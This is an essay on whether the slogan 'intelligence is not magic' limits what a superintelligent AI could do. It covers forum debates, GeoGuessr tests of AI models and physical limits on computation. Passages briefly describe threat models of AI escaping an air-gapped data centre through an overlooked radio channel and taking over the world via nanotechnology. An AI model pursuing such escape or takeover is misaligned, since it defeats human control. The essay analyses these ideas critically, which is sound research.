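# What "intelligence is not magic" does and does not show about the limits of superintelligent AI

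## The argument, its premises and the meanings of "magic"

"Intelligence is not magic" is a common reply to the prediction that a superintelligent AI would transform or endanger the world. People who use the phrase point out that any mind, however powerful, must obey the laws of physics. Many of them conclude that even a very advanced AI will change the world only as quickly as earlier major technologies did, and in similar ways.

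A typical version of the argument appears in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* (Expertium, 2025), posted in June on the discussion forum LessWrong. Expertium recalled a commenter on Scott Alexander's blog who had argued that a superintelligent AI could not do anything too weird, because intelligence is not magic, and that business as usual would therefore continue. Expertium granted that the commenter was right "in a purely technical sense", but argued that people's threshold for magic is so low that some living humans already pass it. One of them is a man who has named the country in a photograph showing only sky.

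Intelligence has no agreed definition. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye defines it as an agent's capacity to encode, retrieve and manipulate information to decide how to behave, and admits that this definition is full of holes. It is adequate here. A superintelligence is then a system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks while remaining subject to physical law. The last condition excludes a being that could suspend gravity by thinking, so the dispute is only about what a superintelligence could do within physical law.

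Capability is what a system can achieve in the world with given resources, not how well it thinks. A brilliant prisoner with no money and no friends outside has plenty of intelligence but little capability. Readers of Expertium's post disagreed about how this distinction applied to one of its examples, a drug lord whose cartel kept running while he was in prison. Cole Wyeth objected that the man had probably relied on money and connections he already had. Expertium answered that steering a network full of adversaries is itself a form of intelligence. Another reader thought the label hardly mattered, because people fear what an AI might be able to do, and a less intelligent system that can do the same things by brute force is just as dangerous.

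### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the not-magic argument runs as follows.

1. No intelligence can break physical law.
2. The feats that people predict of a superintelligence would require breaking physical law, or lie beyond some other firm limit.
3. So a superintelligence will do nothing very strange.
4. So the world will go on with business as usual.

Almost nobody disputes step 1. A contributor to *The Three AI Pills*, another LessWrong discussion, thinks it is unreasonable to doubt that superintelligence is coming, but still says the unbounded potential of cognition lies "within the laws of physics". The only dissent under Expertium's post came from a reader, BryceStansfield, who agreed that nothing can break the real laws of nature but suspected that some textbook laws, perhaps those of thermodynamics, are artefacts of human models.

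That suspicion is probably wrong about thermodynamics, but it exposes an ambiguity in "physical law". If the term means the true laws, whatever they turn out to be, step 1 holds by definition but rules out no particular machine, because nobody has the complete list. If it means the laws physicists know today, step 1 rules out particular machines, such as a perpetual-motion engine, but becomes an empirical claim, albeit an extremely well supported one. A sceptic who wants to name feats that a superintelligence could never perform has to rely on the known laws.

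The argument depends mostly on step 2, which people rarely state. Richard Windsor, an analyst at Edison Investment Research, does state it. AIwire's *Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2017) quotes his view that "it will be the laws of physics that prevent dystopian predictions from coming true". Windsor is claiming that the predictions themselves conflict with physics, which is a much stronger claim than that AI must obey physics. To support it, one would have to take a prediction and show which physical law it conflicts with.

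*Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the predictions in question: that an AI could escape from a data centre with no network connection, build nanomachines out of simple components, or push through physical bottlenecks to remake the economy within months. Alexander then has his "more sober thinkers" reply that these things *might* be physically impossible. That hedge is fair, but the conclusion must be hedged too. If these feats might be impossible, it follows only that a superintelligence might do nothing very strange, which its most worried critics would readily accept.

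Step 2 also has to set a limit general enough to cover feats that no one has thought of yet. Even if a physicist proved that all three feats on Alexander's list were impossible, the sceptic could not conclude "nothing very strange" in step 3, because a superintelligence could do something strange that is not on the list.

The move from step 3 to step 4 also has a gap, since a world can change enormously without anything strange happening in it. Viliam, replying to Expertium, argued that one person with an extreme skill is at the edge of business as usual, while one system with all such skills, able to run many copies of itself in parallel, would be "a completely different game". Wyeth thought Viliam had assumed most of the conclusion, and asked why an AI should be expected to acquire every rare human skill together. Expertium pointed to language models, which already have above-average knowledge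 of a great many fields at once. That is decent evidence for breadth of knowledge, but weaker evidence for many extreme skills in one system, which Viliam's argument requires.

Another argument for expecting business as usual does not depend on physics. One reader of Astral Codex Ten observed that people have lived with bewildering inventions since the discovery of fire, and that a machine that astonished us about as much as electricity or the atomic bomb did would be business as usual. This is a reasonable remark about how people react to novelty, but it is odd as reassurance, because business as usual would then include inventions like the atomic bomb.

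### Three things that "magic" can mean

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the word "magic", which people in this debate use to mean breaking physical law, doing something that the onlooker cannot explain, or getting any result on demand.

In step 1, "magic" means breaking physical law, and it is true that intelligence cannot do that. In step 3, the word means doing things that leave us baffled, and the claim that a superintelligence will not do such things is doubtful. Because both steps use the same word, a person can move from the true claim to the doubtful one without noticing.

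The argument can shift between two meanings of "magic", as an example from MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) shows. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered an AI researcher who doubted that machines could rapidly improve themselves. The example is an air conditioner. Someone in 1517 who hears of a box that cools a house in August without ice might reason that nothing can work magic, that such a box would be magic, and that there is therefore no such box. "Magic" means breaking the laws of nature in the first premise, but something that nobody in 1517 could explain in the second. The box does exist, and it breaks no law of nature. It compresses a fluid, which makes the fluid hotter than the air outdoors, so heat flows out of the house. It then lets the fluid expand, which makes it colder than the air indoors, so it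 absorbs heat from the rooms. A motor supplies the work that drives the cycle.

Yudkowsky proposed that the year 2017 has "magic" relative to 1517, meaning that people in 2017 solve problems with strategies that people in 1517 could not have recognised as solutions even with a description in front of them. This is a more exact claim than that 2017 would impress them. The blueprint would not have helped them, because the design depends on a relation between pressure and temperature, and without knowing that relation they could not have seen why it would work.

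Alexander describes two views on whether anything similar still lies ahead of us. Believers in superintelligence compare us to a chimpanzee who feels safe up a tree because he cannot conceive of ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. The skeptics answer that the step from chimpanzee to human may have been a one-time gain. Humans cannot build starships but can tell stories about them, so a starship built by something cleverer than us would be roughly what we expected. On this view, a superintelligence might do many things that we cannot, but we could imagine nearly all of them.

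*Davidmanheim's Shortform* raises a related doubt about art. A superintelligent composer might write music that has a brilliant structure but sounds like static to us, and Davidmanheim is unsure whether the idea of greatness so far beyond our reach is coherent. These doubts concern how baffled we would be. They give little support to the view that life would go on as usual, because a starship would be a major change even if it surprised nobody.

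The remaining meaning of "magic" is getting any result on demand. Some enthusiasts do write as if intelligence worked like this, and sceptics are right to object. Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog The Technium, argues that the expectation of a superhuman AI takeover rests on five assumptions that have no evidence behind them, one of which is that intelligence can expand without limit. He may well be right about that. But a limited mind can still be powerful. Human intelligence is certainly limited, yet humans have cleared a good deal of the forest that chimpanzees live in.

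### What Clarke's third law claims

Both sides often cite the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who formulated three adages about technology between 1962 and 1973. The third is "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." If a technology is far enough ahead of what an observer knows, the observer cannot tell it from the supernatural. This describes the observer's ignorance and has no bearing on what is possible. Clarke did not claim the converse, that anything that looks like magic is a technology somebody could build.

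Wheatley (2025), in *It isn't magic*, uses the law against people who dismiss AI as "just maths". He lists dozens of feats that would once have seemed magical and that ordinary science now performs, including replacing a living person's heart with one from a corpse and analysing the atmosphere of a planet 869 light-years away. The list is good evidence that "it would be like magic" is a poor reason for calling something impossible, but it doesn't show how often magical-sounding things turn out to be possible, because Wheatley picked the successes. Sorcerers also promised things that nobody has delivered, such as perpetual motion and sight of the distant future.

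Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, draws the opposite lesson in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton could not explain how it worked, so he could not tell what its limits were. He might suppose that it would work forever, since prisms do and he knew nothing about charging batteries. Having seen it give light without fire, he might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks that people who talk about artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad competence of a human) are in Newton's position. They do not know its limits, so they speak as if it had none, and nobody can refute them.

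Brooks's picture of AI has dated badly. He wrote that image-labelling programs had no chance of answering simple questions about what a picture showed, and within a decade Alexander watched a commercial model work out where his old holiday photographs had been taken. But Brooks's logical point still holds. Being unable to explain a technology is no reason to call it impossible or to assume it can do anything. Newton's guess about gold illustrates both errors. He would have been wrong about the telephone, and anyone who told him that lead can never become gold would also have been wrong, since physicists have turned lead into gold with nuclear reactions.

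### "It is superintelligent" is not an explanation

Brooks's complaint leads to the best sceptical point, which is that calling a system superintelligent does not explain how it would do something. A good deal of writing about AI proceeds as though it did. In *The Futility of Intelligence*, XiXiDu suggests deleting the word "intelligence" from a prediction that uses it as an explanation, then checking whether the sentence has lost anything. For example, someone might predict that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology (machinery at the scale of molecules) and so take over the world. Without the reference to intelligence, the prediction becomes "The AI is going to take over the world by inventing nanotechnology," and no information is lost.

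The second half of the test replaces "intelligence" with "magic". The claim that superhuman intelligence could use the internet to acquire physical manipulators becomes the claim that superhuman magic could do so. XiXiDu holds that both claims fit exactly the same set of outcomes, so the original is no more informative than the parody. By contrast, saying that a machine is sorting a list with quicksort, a specific sorting procedure, is informative because we can inspect the procedure and work out what it will do.

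Readers of the essay thought this went too far, and one compared "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast leaves out the muscles, but it is still informative because it rules out a head start and lazy opponents. Saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent likewise rules out larger numbers, better weapons and luck.

As another reader pointed out, luck is harder to rule out than it looks. One in sixteen generals of ordinary skill would win four evenly matched battles in a row by chance. Suppose that a genius always wins, and that before the battles we thought genius and ordinary skill equally likely. The four victories then raise the probability of genius to 16/17, about 94 percent. If only one general in a hundred is a genius, the same victories raise it to only about 14 percent. The explanation that a general won because he was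 brilliant is easy to give after the event, and how likely it is to be true depends on how common brilliance was to begin with.

The word "intelligence" is more useful in forecasts, where we can use it to predict an outcome across many tasks without predicting the method. We expect a human to beat a dog at chess, and the essay's defenders of the word noted that reading a treatise on war to the dog will not make it a general. The same reader who worried about luck imagined losing to a superintelligence by tripping over a rock at the crucial moment. The superintelligence would have put a few trick rocks in the right places, because filling the landscape with them would be wasteful. Its explanation of why it chose those places would take months to check and would then turn out to be common sense and close observation, applied over and over.

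So XiXiDu's test is too harsh on the word "intelligent" but about right on the forecasts. Calling a system "much more intelligent" does support the expectation that it will win where better thinking wins. But whether better thinking is what we lack to build molecular machinery depends on facts about chemistry and laboratories. A forecaster who wants to be believed has to supply a mechanism, a precedent, or at least a reason to think that better thinking is what we lack.

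The test counts equally against the slogan. If someone says that AI will not cure ageing within five years because intelligence is not magic, removing the reason leaves the forecast unchanged. The sceptic also needs to name a mechanism, in this case something that would prevent a cure in that time.

### Limits that could rescue step 2

Some candidates for that mechanism are upper bounds, which are proven limits that no system can exceed. An upper bound may lie far above anything yet achieved. Light speed, for example, is an upper bound for spacecraft, and no spacecraft has reached a thousandth of it. Raye's essay lists many limits that would apply to any reasoner, evolved or engineered, but Raye concedes at the end that a superintelligence could get "absurd amounts of knowledge" merely by making better use of the computers already on Earth. To save step 2, a limit has to be tight as well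 as real, meaning that it lies near the level humans have already reached.

The most familiar limits are physical. Signals cannot travel faster than light, computation uses energy, and a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information. Other limits concern what evidence can establish. Some rival theories fit every observation equally well, and some questions of cause and effect cannot be settled by observation alone, however much data one collects.

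Unpredictability is another limit. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so the measurement precision needed for a reliable forecast grows exponentially with the forecast's length. *The Power of Intelligence* argues from this that some abilities have provable limits that no amount of intelligence would remove.

Computational hardness is more contested. In many planning and scheduling problems, the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and Raye thinks this hobbles even the best computer in the universe. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that the objection rests on many questionable premises and overlooks how valuable a small advantage in intelligence can be.

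Of the candidates, slow work in the physical world has the least mathematics behind it. Experiments take time and require materials and access to the thing under study. Raye writes that a superintelligence sealed in a room with all the data humanity has ever gathered would eventually have to leave and try something, but no theorem determines how soon.

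## Feats that look impossible but rest on ordinary information

People often call a feat impossible because they do not know what information the performer has. Trevor Rainbolt plays GeoGuessr, an online game that shows a random scene from Google Street View and asks the player to mark its location on a world map. In a clip broadcast by WYSO (2022), Rainbolt looked only at the dirt, remarked on light grey soil and a very dry climate, and guessed northern Botswana. He was right, though a little too far west. The guess seems uncanny to people who do not know that soil colour varies from region to region, and Rainbolt had learned a good deal of that variation.

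A bit of evidence is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. One bit cuts 200 countries to 100, a second cuts them to 50, and about 7.6 bits are enough to identify a single country. In general, it takes log₂ N bits to identify one of N equally likely possibilities.

A 1920 by 1080 screenshot with 24 bits of colour per pixel stores about 50 million bits. Nearly all of them have no bearing on the location, and neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another. Still, it is risky to say after only a glance that a picture gives no clue to the country, because that amounts to claiming that fewer than eight of those 50 million bits are useful.

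Even a photo of empty sky can contain clues to where it was taken. Willison (2025) quotes a competitive player who says that in Senegal, Montenegro and Albania, the software that joins Street View's pictures together left large rifts in the sky. The rifts do not explain Rainbolt's guess on his most famous sky photo, which came from Indonesia, but they are the kind of clue an ordinary viewer would not think to look for.

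### Five people who seem to do magic

Rainbolt is the first of Expertium's five human examples. Besides working out where the sky photo was taken, he has recognised Jordan from its pavement. He can also name a country after seeing a picture for a tenth of a second. One commenter replied that the video of these feats is heavily cherry-picked.

That objection is serious. A player with a 1 in 50 chance of naming the right country by luck has an 87 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and he can post the success and discard the rest. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted to see Rainbolt guess 100 sky photos in a row, which would settle the matter. Rainbolt's own remarks don't settle it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, he attributes one of his sky guesses to luck but says he could never explain another, and he seems to be using some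 real skill.

Another commenter attributed most of the skill to practice. The Spinoff reports that Rainbolt studied guides and played every night after work and from 10am to 10pm at weekends, and that he readily admits he is not the best player in the world.

Joaquín Guzmán, the imprisoned drug lord, is the weakest of the five examples. Lukas Finnveden strengthened the objection that Guzmán had money and connections with an account in which his brother ran the cartel while associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff. Expertium conceded that an AI confined to a computer would have no such money, but doubted that this would make a big difference. Sergey Nechayev, a Russian revolutionary mentioned in the comments, is a better example. If the account there is accurate, he won over his guards with propaganda and made contact with a terrorist cell outside, mostly by talking.

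The next two feats are astonishing in a human but much less so in a machine. The artist Stephen Wiltshire flew over New York in a helicopter for 20 minutes, then made a nineteen-foot drawing of the city with the right number of floors and windows on every building. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen has played ten people at once while blindfolded. A camera can record windows, and a chess program doesn't need to see a board. One commenter argued that blindfold play may not take much extra skill for a strong player, because reading many moves ahead already requires picturing positions that aren't on the board. Another commenter, Bunthut, thought the only magical part of such feats is that a human brain performs them. If so, they are a poor guide to what should surprise us in a computer.

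The last example is Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator who persuaded two armed bank robbers over the telephone to surrender. Finnveden, who called his own impression "pretty uninformed", suggested that surrounded hostage-takers in the United States often do best by giving up, because the police will not let them trade hostages for an escape. If so, Voss persuaded dangerous men to act in their own interest. That is impressive, but it could happen even if persuasive skill levels off not far above the ordinary human level. Controlled studies of AI persuasion are better evidence on whether it does.

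Rainbolt's case holds up best against the objections, even without his luckiest clips. He uses soil, road markings and utility poles, which anyone can see and other players can learn to use. His success is good evidence that onlookers are often wrong when they feel "nobody could know that", but it is not evidence that such skills bring much power. Cole Wyeth pointed out that anyone could replicate two of the five feats with a camera and a chess engine, and that doing so would not make them "god emperor".

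### Alexander's test of o3

It is harder to know whether a superintelligence's methods would be unforeseeable to humans, as a helicopter is to the chimpanzee in Scott Alexander's example, or at least imaginable, as a starship is. Alexander wrote in May 2025 that he first felt he had real evidence on this when he watched o3, then OpenAI's latest model, play GeoGuessr. The journalist Kelsey Piper had shown it a photo of a beach, and it had correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California.

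Some people suspected that o3 had cheated, for example by reading location data hidden in the image file. So Alexander took one scene from Street View and several of his own old photos that were not online. He copied screenshots of them into a drawing program to clear any hidden data, flipped them left to right, and gave them to o3 with a long set of instructions that Piper had written. Astral Codex Ten reports these results:

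| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, featureless plain | Near Amistad, on the Texas–New Mexico border | The Llano Estacado, which is the right region; its exact point was about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | North of Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km |
| A college dorm room | Rohnert Park, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example |
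| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
| A close-up of a brown river | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi; the Mekong came fourth |
| The house with the same lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The photos that o3 failed to place contained little information about their location. In the dorm room photo, o3 found evidence of the date but not of the place. It dated the photo to between 2000 and 2007, partly because the image was grainy, and Alexander had taken it in about 2005. Most of the information in the lawn photo was about things other than its location. A reader of Astral Codex Ten recognised ryegrass by its shine and inferred that the owner was no gardener and had neither dogs nor children. But people plant ryegrass almost everywhere outside the tropics, so the species hardly narrows down the location.

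For Alexander's river photo, o3 reasoned that upstream dams now trap the Mekong's silt and have made its water less brown, but the picture was from 2008. When he supplied the year in a new session, o3 ranked the Mekong first as the best match for the colour, although it chose a stretch near Phnom Penh, over a thousand miles from the right one.

Alexander thought o3 really was that good, but the test calmed him slightly, because o3 seemed to use cues humans can understand, such as vegetation, rock and the colour of sky and water, and because it failed on pictures with too little information. He wondered whether this calmer view was saner, or whether astonishing things just feel this way once they have happened.

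The calmer view seems right about this test. Alexander could not have done what o3 did, but he could understand how it might be done, so o3 is closer to the starship than to the helicopter. But the cues a model names may not be the ones that led to its answer. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) asked three expert players to write down the clues they used, then scored other explanations from 0 to 100 by how well they matched. The experts averaged about 57 against one another, and the best AI model scored about 44. A language model that knew the location but had not seen the picture scored 18 by inventing plausible clues.

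It is also doubtful that o3 was far beyond human ability. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* describes a five-round match in which o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson, although its guess was closer in only two rounds. Alexander doubted that this put o3 merely at the top of the human range, because he thought the pictures were too easy and because Patterson had not used Piper's instructions. A later test undermines the second reason. Goedecke's *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026) reports that o3's median error on 200 public photos was 83 km with a simple request and 102 km with Piper's instructions.

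Readers who tried o3 on their own photos got uneven results. When Disordered Fermion tested it on ten pictures, the model named the exact resort in Costa Rica but mistook central Illinois for Japan and Buffalo, New York, for South Wales. Fermion noticed that it did best on tourist destinations, which Alexander considered the most useful rule of thumb anyone had found. Another reader, Daniel Kang, suggested that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on many tasks like GeoGuessr, since the answers are easy to check. If so, o3 got its skill from practice, much as Rainbolt did. Alexander found this plausible but noted that models with less such training did almost as well.

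### How many bits the guesses required

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. If every square kilometre is equally likely beforehand, a correct guess that narrows the location to an area of A square kilometres requires

bits = log₂(149,000,000 / A).

o3 gave a margin of error of 8 km for its guess about the Nepal photo. A circle with that radius covers about 200 square kilometres, or one part in 740,000 of Earth's land, so picking it out takes about 19.5 bits of information. Nobody measured the distance between the guess and the place where the photo was taken, and Alexander remembers only that he was on the trail between Gorak Shep and the peak of Kala Pattar. But when he plotted the coordinates o3 gave, the trail was close enough to leave little doubt that he had stood inside the circle.

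The Llano Estacado measures roughly 300 by 100 miles, or 78,000 square kilometres, so naming it correctly requires about 11 bits of information. The exact point o3 chose gives almost the same figure, because a circle with a 110-mile radius covers about 98,000 square kilometres. Alexander found the guess about the plain creepy enough to stop using Street View pictures, but the Nepal guess was nearly 400 times as precise.

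Both figures overstate how much information o3 had to get from the pictures, because people do not take photographs evenly across the land. A reader called Rappatoni made this objection to the Nepal result. The photo showed a flag among rocks beside a trodden path, and the area around Everest Base Camp, about 3.3 km from Gorak Shep, is an obvious guess for where a hiker would plant one. Alexander replied that o3's reasoning had followed the trail rather than jumping straight to the camp. But the trail is popular. If one in 500 photos of this kind comes from it, singling it out takes only about 9 bits from the picture, and knowledge of where hikers go supplies the remaining 10 or so.

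*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Street View has little or no imagery of mainland China or of much of Russia and Africa. A GeoGuessr player who knows this can rule out a large part of the world before looking at the picture.

It was fair for o3 to combine the photo with what it had learned from a vast number of other photos and texts. But because its answer depended on that knowledge, its success lends little support to the much stronger claim that a superintelligence could infer physical laws from a few images.

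### Photo location by AI in 2026

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger test in *Not Where You Think*. They collected 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, leaving out any with famous landmarks or other direct indications of the place. Google's Gemini-3-Flash, using a procedure they designed, came within 1 km of the true location on 25.7 percent of the photos and within 25 km on 58.5 percent. By the formula above, a guess within 1 km requires about 25.5 bits, six more than the Nepal guess that impressed Alexander. All but 46 of the photos came from existing collections, so the model may have seen some of them in training, and the earlier point about uneven coverage also applies. But Shi and colleagues counted the failures as well as the successes, which makes this much better evidence than a handful of striking guesses.

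AI models can locate street scenes far more accurately than ordinary people. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models and six volunteers, all beginners or intermediate players, by letting them explore Street View scenes in 100 cities. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km, compared with 996 km for the volunteers. But a model could get within a few kilometres by recognising only the city, because every scene was within two miles of the city's central coordinates.

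The best human players still have a small lead in the tests that include them. Mao and colleagues gave 23 models 42 rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championship. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, while the better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770. These scores correspond to errors of about 207 km and 70 km, a difference of roughly three bits of information. The players were limited to a minute per round, but they had a map, and counting only the better of two guesses raised the human average. Claude Opus 4.8 improved to 4,646 points when the researchers stopped it from moving around the scene, so it could find most of the clues it needed from the starting point.

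The results were similar for naming the country. In the tests by Talreja and colleagues, the reigning world champion was right 97.3 percent of the time and the best model 91.2 percent. But one of the two other experts, also in the game's top division, scored 90 percent, so the model was already within the range of elite players.

Newer models are not always better at locating photos, so general progress in AI does not guarantee progress on every skill. On the photos that Goedecke used, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had median errors of 163 km and 157 km, nearly twice that of the older o3. When the investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 location tests in June 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first, but Google Lens, an image search tool, beat most of the other models, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*.

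### Information that nobody had noticed

GeoGuessr players knew about the clues in soil and road markings before AI models used them. In other cases, a signal contains information that even specialists had missed. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported in Nature Biomedical Engineering that a neural network could identify a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known how to do. Given one man's retina and one woman's, it would correctly identify which was which about 97 percent of the time. Its age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average. It was much worse at distinguishing smokers from non-smokers, getting about 71 percent of such pairs right, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

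Sound can leave traces in silent video. Abe Davis and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere showed in 2014 that they could partly recover speech from footage of a crisp packet behind soundproof glass. The sound makes the packet vibrate by far less than the width of a pixel, but a program can detect the movement by combining tiny changes across the whole image. Their best results came from cameras that record thousands of frames per second, and they recovered less with an ordinary camera.

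Anyone who had ruled out either feat because "the information isn't there" would have been wrong. That doesn't mean every feat that looks impossible can be done this way. We usually hear about the signals that turned out to be rich in information, not the many that researchers searched without finding anything. Sometimes the information really is absent. If two universities bought the same furniture for identical rooms, no intelligence, however great, could tell from a photo which room it showed.

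Many feats that people predict of a superintelligence also require more than reading information already there. To escape from a data centre with no network connection, an AI would need a physical channel to the outside, such as a radio signal that its hardware can produce and a receiver that can pick it up. A superintelligence might well find a channel the designers had overlooked. But whether one exists depends on the hardware and the building, and o3's guess about a trail in Nepal isn't evidence either way.

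## What physical law forbids and how far away its limits are

Some feats are impossible for any mind, however much information it has. Nobody can send a signal faster than light, build a machine that runs forever without a source of energy, or erase a bit of computer memory without giving off a little heat. How much these limits support the sceptic's case depends on how tightly they constrain what a superintelligent AI could do.

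The speed of light already constrains computers. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) points out that light travels only 16 cm in one clock cycle of NVIDIA's H100, a chip widely used for AI. If half of an AI's hardware were in London and half in Sydney, a message between them would take at least 57 milliseconds, or about 100 million clock cycles.

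Conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine that creates energy from nothing. The second law of thermodynamics rules out one that would draw heat from its surroundings and turn all of it into useful work with no other effect. In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described how cleverness might defeat the second law. He imagined a tiny being, later known as Maxwell's demon, at a door between two chambers of gas. The demon would open the door only for fast molecules going one way and slow ones going the other, which would make one chamber hot and the other cold. An engine could then run on the temperature difference.

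The Maxwell's demon thought experiment is the closest thing in physics to a test of whether intelligence can break a law of nature, and it shows that intelligence can't. The demon has to record what it learns about each molecule. Its memory eventually fills up, and erasing it gives off enough heat to cancel the gain from sorting the molecules.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum in 1961. A memory cell holding an unknown bit can be in either of two states. To erase it is to put it into one fixed state, say 0, whatever it held before. That halves the number of states the cell could be in, and so lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least the same amount. An amount of heat Q flowing into surroundings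 at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Physicists in France and Germany first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012. Four years later, another team flipped a bit in a tiny magnet using only 44 percent more energy than the theoretical minimum. Faster erasure takes more energy, so a working computer could approach the minimum only by running slowly.

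Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, such as AND, which outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs. NOT loses no information, because you can work out its input from its output. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann mistakenly speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any computation with reversible operations alone, so physics sets no minimum on the energy that thinking must dissipate. Real computers make errors, though, and correcting them means erasing bits, which does dissipate energy.

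### The limits of matter itself

Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, also calculated the most computing that one kilogram of matter in a one-litre box could do. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time, πħ/2E, for a system with average energy E to change into a clearly different state (ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π). The system can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass, E = mc², it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd estimated that it could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

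To reach these figures, the computer would have to turn its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees. Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with one error in ten billion operations, it would need about 4 × 10²⁶ watts to get rid of its errors, slightly more than the Sun gives off. For ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. He warns that engineers may never reach any of these limits.

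In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein proposed a more general limit on information, which he derived by imagining what happens when someone drops an object into a black hole. If the object held too much entropy for its energy, the total entropy of the universe would fall. To prevent this, the entropy S, measured in units of k, must satisfy

S ≤ 2πER/ħc,

where E is the object's total energy, including its mass, and R is the radius of a sphere that contains it. For Lloyd's litre-sized computer, the bound works out at about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, tens of billions of times more than his own estimate of its memory.

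Bekenstein maintained in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* that nobody disputes the bound for complete, isolated objects with weak gravity. The physicist Don Page is more guarded in his review *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018), where he holds that whether the bound is true depends on which systems one considers and how one defines entropy (S), energy (E) and size (R). The disagreement doesn't affect the argument about AI, because the bound is so loose. In *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems* (2014), Bekenstein considered it too weak to be of practical use in limiting a planned computer's memory.

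### How far AI could go before physics stopped it

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, written for the research group Forethought, estimated how much further effective compute could grow. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for how well software uses it, so a program that gets the same result with a tenth of the arithmetic raises it tenfold. They put the possible growth at about 13 factors of ten through better software, 6 through better chips and 5 through using more of the energy available on Earth. The total is 24 factors of ten, or a trillion trillion. They call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

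The software figure is mostly guesswork and isn't derived from any law of physics. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. They expected training GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, to take 10²⁹ operations, which would make the model five factors of ten less efficient than a person. They then add another 4 to 12 factors of ten because the brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. For example, people spend little of their lives in focused study, and the brain evolved by blind search. The total is between 9 and 17 factors of ten, with a midpoint of 13. The first five have some support, because the brain shows that such efficient learning is possible, but only if the 10²⁴ estimate is about right and an operation in a model is about as useful as one in a brain.

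The chip figure does use a law of physics. Davidson and colleagues take Landauer's limit, rounded to 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule, and assume that multiplying or adding two 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits. The operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which loses at least 8 bits, and they allow a little extra for intermediate steps. This gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They put the chips of early 2025 at about 10¹³, which is lower by a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 factors of ten.

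The result is almost the same for 2026 hardware. According to NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt site full of its Vera Rubin systems can perform 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, or 7 × 10¹² per joule. A single rack performs about 5.6 × 10¹² per joule at its maximum design power of 227 kilowatts. Both are peak rates that real programs seldom reach, and both are a little below the 10¹³ that Davidson and colleagues assumed. One operation at the 100-megawatt site uses about 50 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

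Progress towards the ceiling looks slower when chips are compared using numbers of the same length. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives one Rubin chip a power rating of 2.3 kilowatts. At that power it would perform about 1.7 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, only a quarter more than the H100. Rubin's designers concentrated on 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, and chip designers cannot keep shortening the numbers for long.

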